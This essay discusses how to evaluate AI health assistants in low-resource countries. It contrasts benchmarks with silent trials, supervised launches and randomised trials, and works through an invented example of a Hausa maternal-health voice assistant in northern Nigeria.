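| Product | Do people use it and return? | Counts of people who use it once and repeatedly | Removing a long registration form raised completed sign-ups by 21% |
| User | Does it change what people think or do? | A behavioural measure, a short survey and an early warning of harm | About seven in ten users in a Kenyan survey said they had acted on its advice |
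| Impact | Does it improve health, income or learning? | A comparison group, a large enough sample and a fixed or labelled version | Randomised trials are under way |

When a phone company waived data charges for FarmerChat, queries to the service rose by 31%, although other changes at the same time could explain part of the increase. A benchmark would not show how data charges affect use.

The four levels also rely on deployment assumptions. The playbook tells developers to link each action in the product to a unique user ID. If four women share one phone and each asks one question, the developer will count one returning user instead of four one-time users.

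### Tests between a benchmark and a trial

Most developers can't go straight from a benchmark to a randomised trial. Four smaller tests can check some of the assumptions in between.

| Test | What it can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Degrading the inputs | Effects of noise, dialect, weak phones, lost messages and smaller models | How common these conditions are, or what users do |
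| Recording local questions | How people ask and what they leave out | What they do with the reply |
| Running the system silently | Performance on live cases and local data | How people react to its advice |
| A small supervised launch | Whether people use, understand and follow it | Rare harms, or results without supervision |

An evaluator can test an assumption by taking questions the model can answer and making the conditions worse in a controlled way, for example by adding noise to a recording or switching to a cheaper phone. Because the questions stay the same, any large change in the answers probably comes from the new conditions. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) varied the language and the size of the model. All six models answered medical questions competently in English. One of the most capable commercial models also followed clinical guidelines in Hausa, a major West African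 language, but the smaller models that a poor clinic could run did not. The study covers only 128 responses on three medical conditions, so it can't show how often such models fail, but it does show that neither an English score nor a larger model's score is enough to call a small model safe in Hausa.

An evaluation can test its assumptions by recording local questions. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 7,143 spoken questions in Kinyarwanda from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. Experts scored answers to about 500 of them. Google's Gemini 2 averaged 4.56 out of 5 in English and beat local general practitioners by 0.83 points, partly because reviewers seemed to prefer its longer answers. The models' scores were only 0.15 points lower on average in Kinyarwanda.

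But the questions were clearer than those a working service would receive. The researchers had trained the health workers to record complete questions in a quiet place, and nurses then rejected 1,534 of the recordings, or 21%, for reasons such as missing information or poor sound. In a made-up example, if a model answered 5% of the accepted questions badly and 50% of the rejected ones, its overall failure rate would be about 15%, three times the rate on the accepted questions. To test the assumption that users ask clear questions, a team should therefore keep the unclear ones and report the results on them separately.

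A silent trial tests a model on real cases as they arrive, without showing its output to the staff treating the patients. *The silent trial*, a 2022 paper, describes a model for predicting a kidney blockage in infants. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than chance, on live patients. The paper reports that the patients' ages, the affected side and the image format had all changed. After these changes were corrected for, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials.

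*Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for a similar test in Rwanda. Community health workers would record 800 ordinary consultations, and a language model would use the transcripts to decide whether to refer each patient. Panels of doctors would judge both the model's decisions and the health workers'. The test uses real consultations instead of invented cases, but the model can't ask its own questions, and emergencies are excluded. The researchers also acknowledge that the study can't show whether patients would do better. Project CANAIRI, an international group writing guidance on silent trials, wants them to be mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

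In a **small supervised launch**, people see the advice, but someone qualified can step in. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends deciding in advance what result would stop the launch. The Kano study was a strict version of a supervised launch, because a physician treated every patient. Abaluck and colleagues concluded that such tools are "not yet a public health priority" in low- and middle-income countries. Relying on the health workers' satisfaction would have led to the opposite conclusion.

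Small launches can't rule out rare harms. If 100 people use an assistant and none is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3%. With 300 people, it could still be as high as about 1%. And if a midwife phones every user afterwards, the results only show how safe the assistant is with those calls.

### A voice assistant for pregnant women

Suppose a non-profit wants to offer a WhatsApp voice assistant to pregnant women in a Hausa-speaking district of northern Nigeria. Many of the women borrow a relative's phone, and the signal comes and goes. Midwives have judged 92% of a large model's answers to written English questions acceptable, but the non-profit can afford only a smaller model. The district and its figures are invented. A card that combines the two proposals might look like this:

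| Question | In the existing test | In the district | Type of assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks? | A midwife writes each question | The woman, or a relative who holds the phone | Task |
| Is the question complete? | Yes | It may omit the stage of pregnancy or a symptom | Task |
| What form does it take? | Written English | Spoken Hausa in a noisy home | Task |
| Which model answers? | A large one | A smaller, cheaper one | Task |
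| Does every message arrive? | Yes | No, the signal fails | Task |
| Is the phone private and at hand? | Yes | Often neither | Outcome |
| Who decides what to do? | The model's answer counts as the decision | The woman and her family | Outcome |
| Is there help to send her to? | The test takes it for granted | A distant health centre and a nurse's phone line | Outcome |
| What counts as success? | A good rating | Care in time for a woman in danger | Outcome |

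In the terms of Pant and colleagues' card, the evidence is "lab only" and the recommendation is "not ready".

To rank the assumptions, the staff consider a woman with a danger sign, such as heavy bleeding or blurred vision. Several steps have to succeed before she gets care through the assistant. For each step, the staff write down their best guess of its success rate and the lowest and highest rates they find believable.

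| Step | Low | Best guess | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She gets hold of a phone in time | 50% | 70% | 90% | 1.8 |
| The messages get through | 75% | 85% | 95% | 1.3 |
| Speech recognition keeps the decisive words | 30% | 60% | 90% | 3.0 |
| The model gives the right urgent advice in Hausa | 60% | 80% | 95% | 1.6 |
| She and her family decide to go | 40% | 60% | 80% | 2.0 |
| She reaches working care in time | 20% | 50% | 80% | 4.0 |

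Multiplying the best guesses gives about 8.6 women in every 100. The low figures give less than one and the high figures give 47, so the staff know very little about how useful the assistant would be. The last column shows how much the uncertainty about each step matters. The largest uncertainties are whether the woman can reach care, whether the recogniser gets her words right and whether her family agrees to go.

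Improving the model alone would change little. In *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare*, Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) trained a model for the Nigerian non-profit HelpMum on more than 36,000 questions and answers about maternal health. Its answers were rated 4.9% better overall than the original model's. If a similar improvement made correct urgent advice 4.9% more common in this district, the figure of 8.6 women would rise to 9.0.

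The non-profit could start with these three tests:

1. **Check that help exists.** For two weeks, staff phone the nurse's line at random hours and find out what transport costs at night from several villages. If someone answers 30 of 50 calls, the line works about 60% of the time, give or take 14 points. This test needs no AI.
2. **Record real questions and put them through the whole system.** Staff ask 150 women to record questions at home on the phones they normally use, including questions that a relative asks for them. Midwives listen to the original recordings and check whether each reply deals with the problem. Staff then repeat the test with some messages missing.
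3. **Play the replies to the people who will act on them.** Staff ask women and, separately, their husbands or mothers-in-law what they would do next and who would have to agree. In private, they also ask the women how quickly they could get a phone, and what they would never ask on it.

The phone calls come first because the results could change the design. If nobody answers the nurse's line at night, the assistant should not promise a nurse, and could instead help families plan transport early in the pregnancy. The non-profit would then have to rewrite the reply, so any earlier test of whether people understand it might be wasted.

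The recordings are also limited, because if 5% of the questions involve a danger sign, 150 recordings will contain only seven or eight such questions. To add more examples, staff could ask women who had an emergency in an earlier pregnancy to describe it as they would have at the time.

If the three tests go well, the non-profit could run the assistant alongside the nurse's line without showing women its answers, then launch it for a small group whom a midwife phones after each conversation. The staff would still need a comparison group, preferably in a randomised trial, to find out how many of the women who reached care would have done so without the assistant.

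### Who uses these methods

The best account of current practice is *How AI evaluation works in practice* (Fuletra and You, 2026), which is based on interviews with organisations in health, justice and social protection. Most of these organisations start with whatever worries them most rather than working through the four levels in order. Cliniva, a women's health provider, was unsure whether users would want its WhatsApp chatbot, so it quickly took a prototype to them. RightWalk Foundation began by asking whether an AI agent helped people use a government apprenticeship website.

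The levels also overlap. Pinky Promise, a reproductive health service, tracks whether patients take their medicine and whether their symptoms go away. Both outcomes depend on the advice, the product and the patient's trust. Intelehealth, which provides telemedicine, measures how often doctors edit or overrule its AI. This measure is easy to collect but hard to interpret, as the Kenyan trial shows, because doctors may overrule good advice or accept bad advice.

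Most of the organisations measure impact through proxies, because trials are slow and need expertise that small teams lack. The interviews came out before Raman and colleagues and Pant and colleagues published their cards, so they provide no evidence on whether anyone uses the cards. There is more evidence that organisations use the four-level playbook. Eight non-profits used it in a year-long programme that began in January 2025, according to The Agency Fund's *Agency Fund Accelerator*. IDinsight's *Governing AI takeaways from the 2026 AI for Good Global Summit* reports that government officials at the summit wanted to know what criteria to use for the systems they buy.

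### Objections

**There are too many settings to test them all.** Five assumptions that can each hold or fail produce 32 combinations. An evaluator can instead run six tests, one where all five assumptions hold and five that each break a different one. A seventh test with all five broken would show whether the problems make each other worse. Raman and colleagues also propose a public database of which assumptions researchers have tested and where.

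This is a good reply for noise, phones and languages, where a result from one district should often apply in the next. It is weaker for human behavior. Attendance after an eye-screening referral was 14.5% in Punjab and 89.1% in Thailand, so a figure from a database could be badly wrong. Each place would still need to measure a few such behaviors itself, just as clinics need to check imaging software on their own patients.

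**People will fill in the cards and ignore them.** This is the hardest objection to answer, and Raman and colleagues concede that nobody has yet validated their card. They suggest conferences could require one with each new benchmark, but this would only ensure the cards exist. A developer could truthfully state on the card that patients don't write like doctors and then launch the chatbot anyway.

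A card is more likely to affect a purchase if the buyer decides beforehand which answers would stop it. The playbook includes a similar step, in which teams set a pass mark before they deploy. A health ministry could refuse to buy a voice service whose card has no result for the district's main language. The seller would then have a reason to run the test, although it could still choose easy conditions.

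Expert review is the main expense, but a small organisation can limit this cost by checking a random sample of answers instead of every one. Rutunda and colleagues paid $9.17 per assessment. They estimate that checking one answer per working day for each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of that price. Reviewing 400 randomly chosen answers would cost about $3,700 at the full price and measure the share of bad answers to within five percentage points.

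The recordings in the worked example would also be affordable. The Rwandan team paid nurses about $0.48 to check each question and linguists about $1.13 to correct each transcript. At those rates, 150 recordings would cost about $240, and one expert assessment of each reply would cost another $1,400. Staff time, travel and phones would be extra.

Small tests can miss rare faults, however. If a model gives a dangerous answer to 5% of questions, a 50-question test has a 92% chance of including at least one of those questions. If the rate is 1%, the chance is only 39%. The playbook's 30 to 50 items are therefore a reasonable minimum for finding common faults, but too few to show that a medical chatbot is safe. The Center for Global Development's *The London Convening* acknowledges that many development organisations and governments can't afford the most advanced methods. For high-risk uses,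 funders who want a safe product will have to pay for larger tests.

**Models are replaced before trial results are published.** OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled patients in the Kenyan trial of the model between April and July 2025 and published the results in 2026, when newer models were available. The delay was even longer for *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026), which studied ChatGPT-3.5 in Nigeria and came out in November 2026, almost four years after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

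Freezing the model during a trial makes the result easier to interpret, but the result can still go out of date. The playbook also allows a small number of labelled versions, so that researchers know which one each person used. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* describes a more flexible approach, in which developers update the model during the trial under agreed rules and keep monitoring it. This keeps the trial closer to current technology, but if results improve halfway through, it is harder to tell which change was responsible.

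Some of a trial's findings go out of date faster than others. A new model can make an accuracy figure obsolete within months, but whether a woman can borrow a phone at night, or whether a clinic has the drug the model recommends, doesn't depend on the model. Developers can therefore rerun the cheap tests of the model's answers after each update and keep the older findings about phones and clinics until local conditions change.

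How people respond to advice is somewhere in between. Clinical officers in the Kenyan trial often set aside some or all of the tool's advice. A newer model might give better explanations and persuade them more often, including when it is wrong. After a major update, a clinic could randomly assign officers to the new or old version for a few weeks and include a few deliberately wrong suggestions in simulated cases. The clinic would then know whether the new version had made officers better at telling good advice from bad or only more likely to agree.
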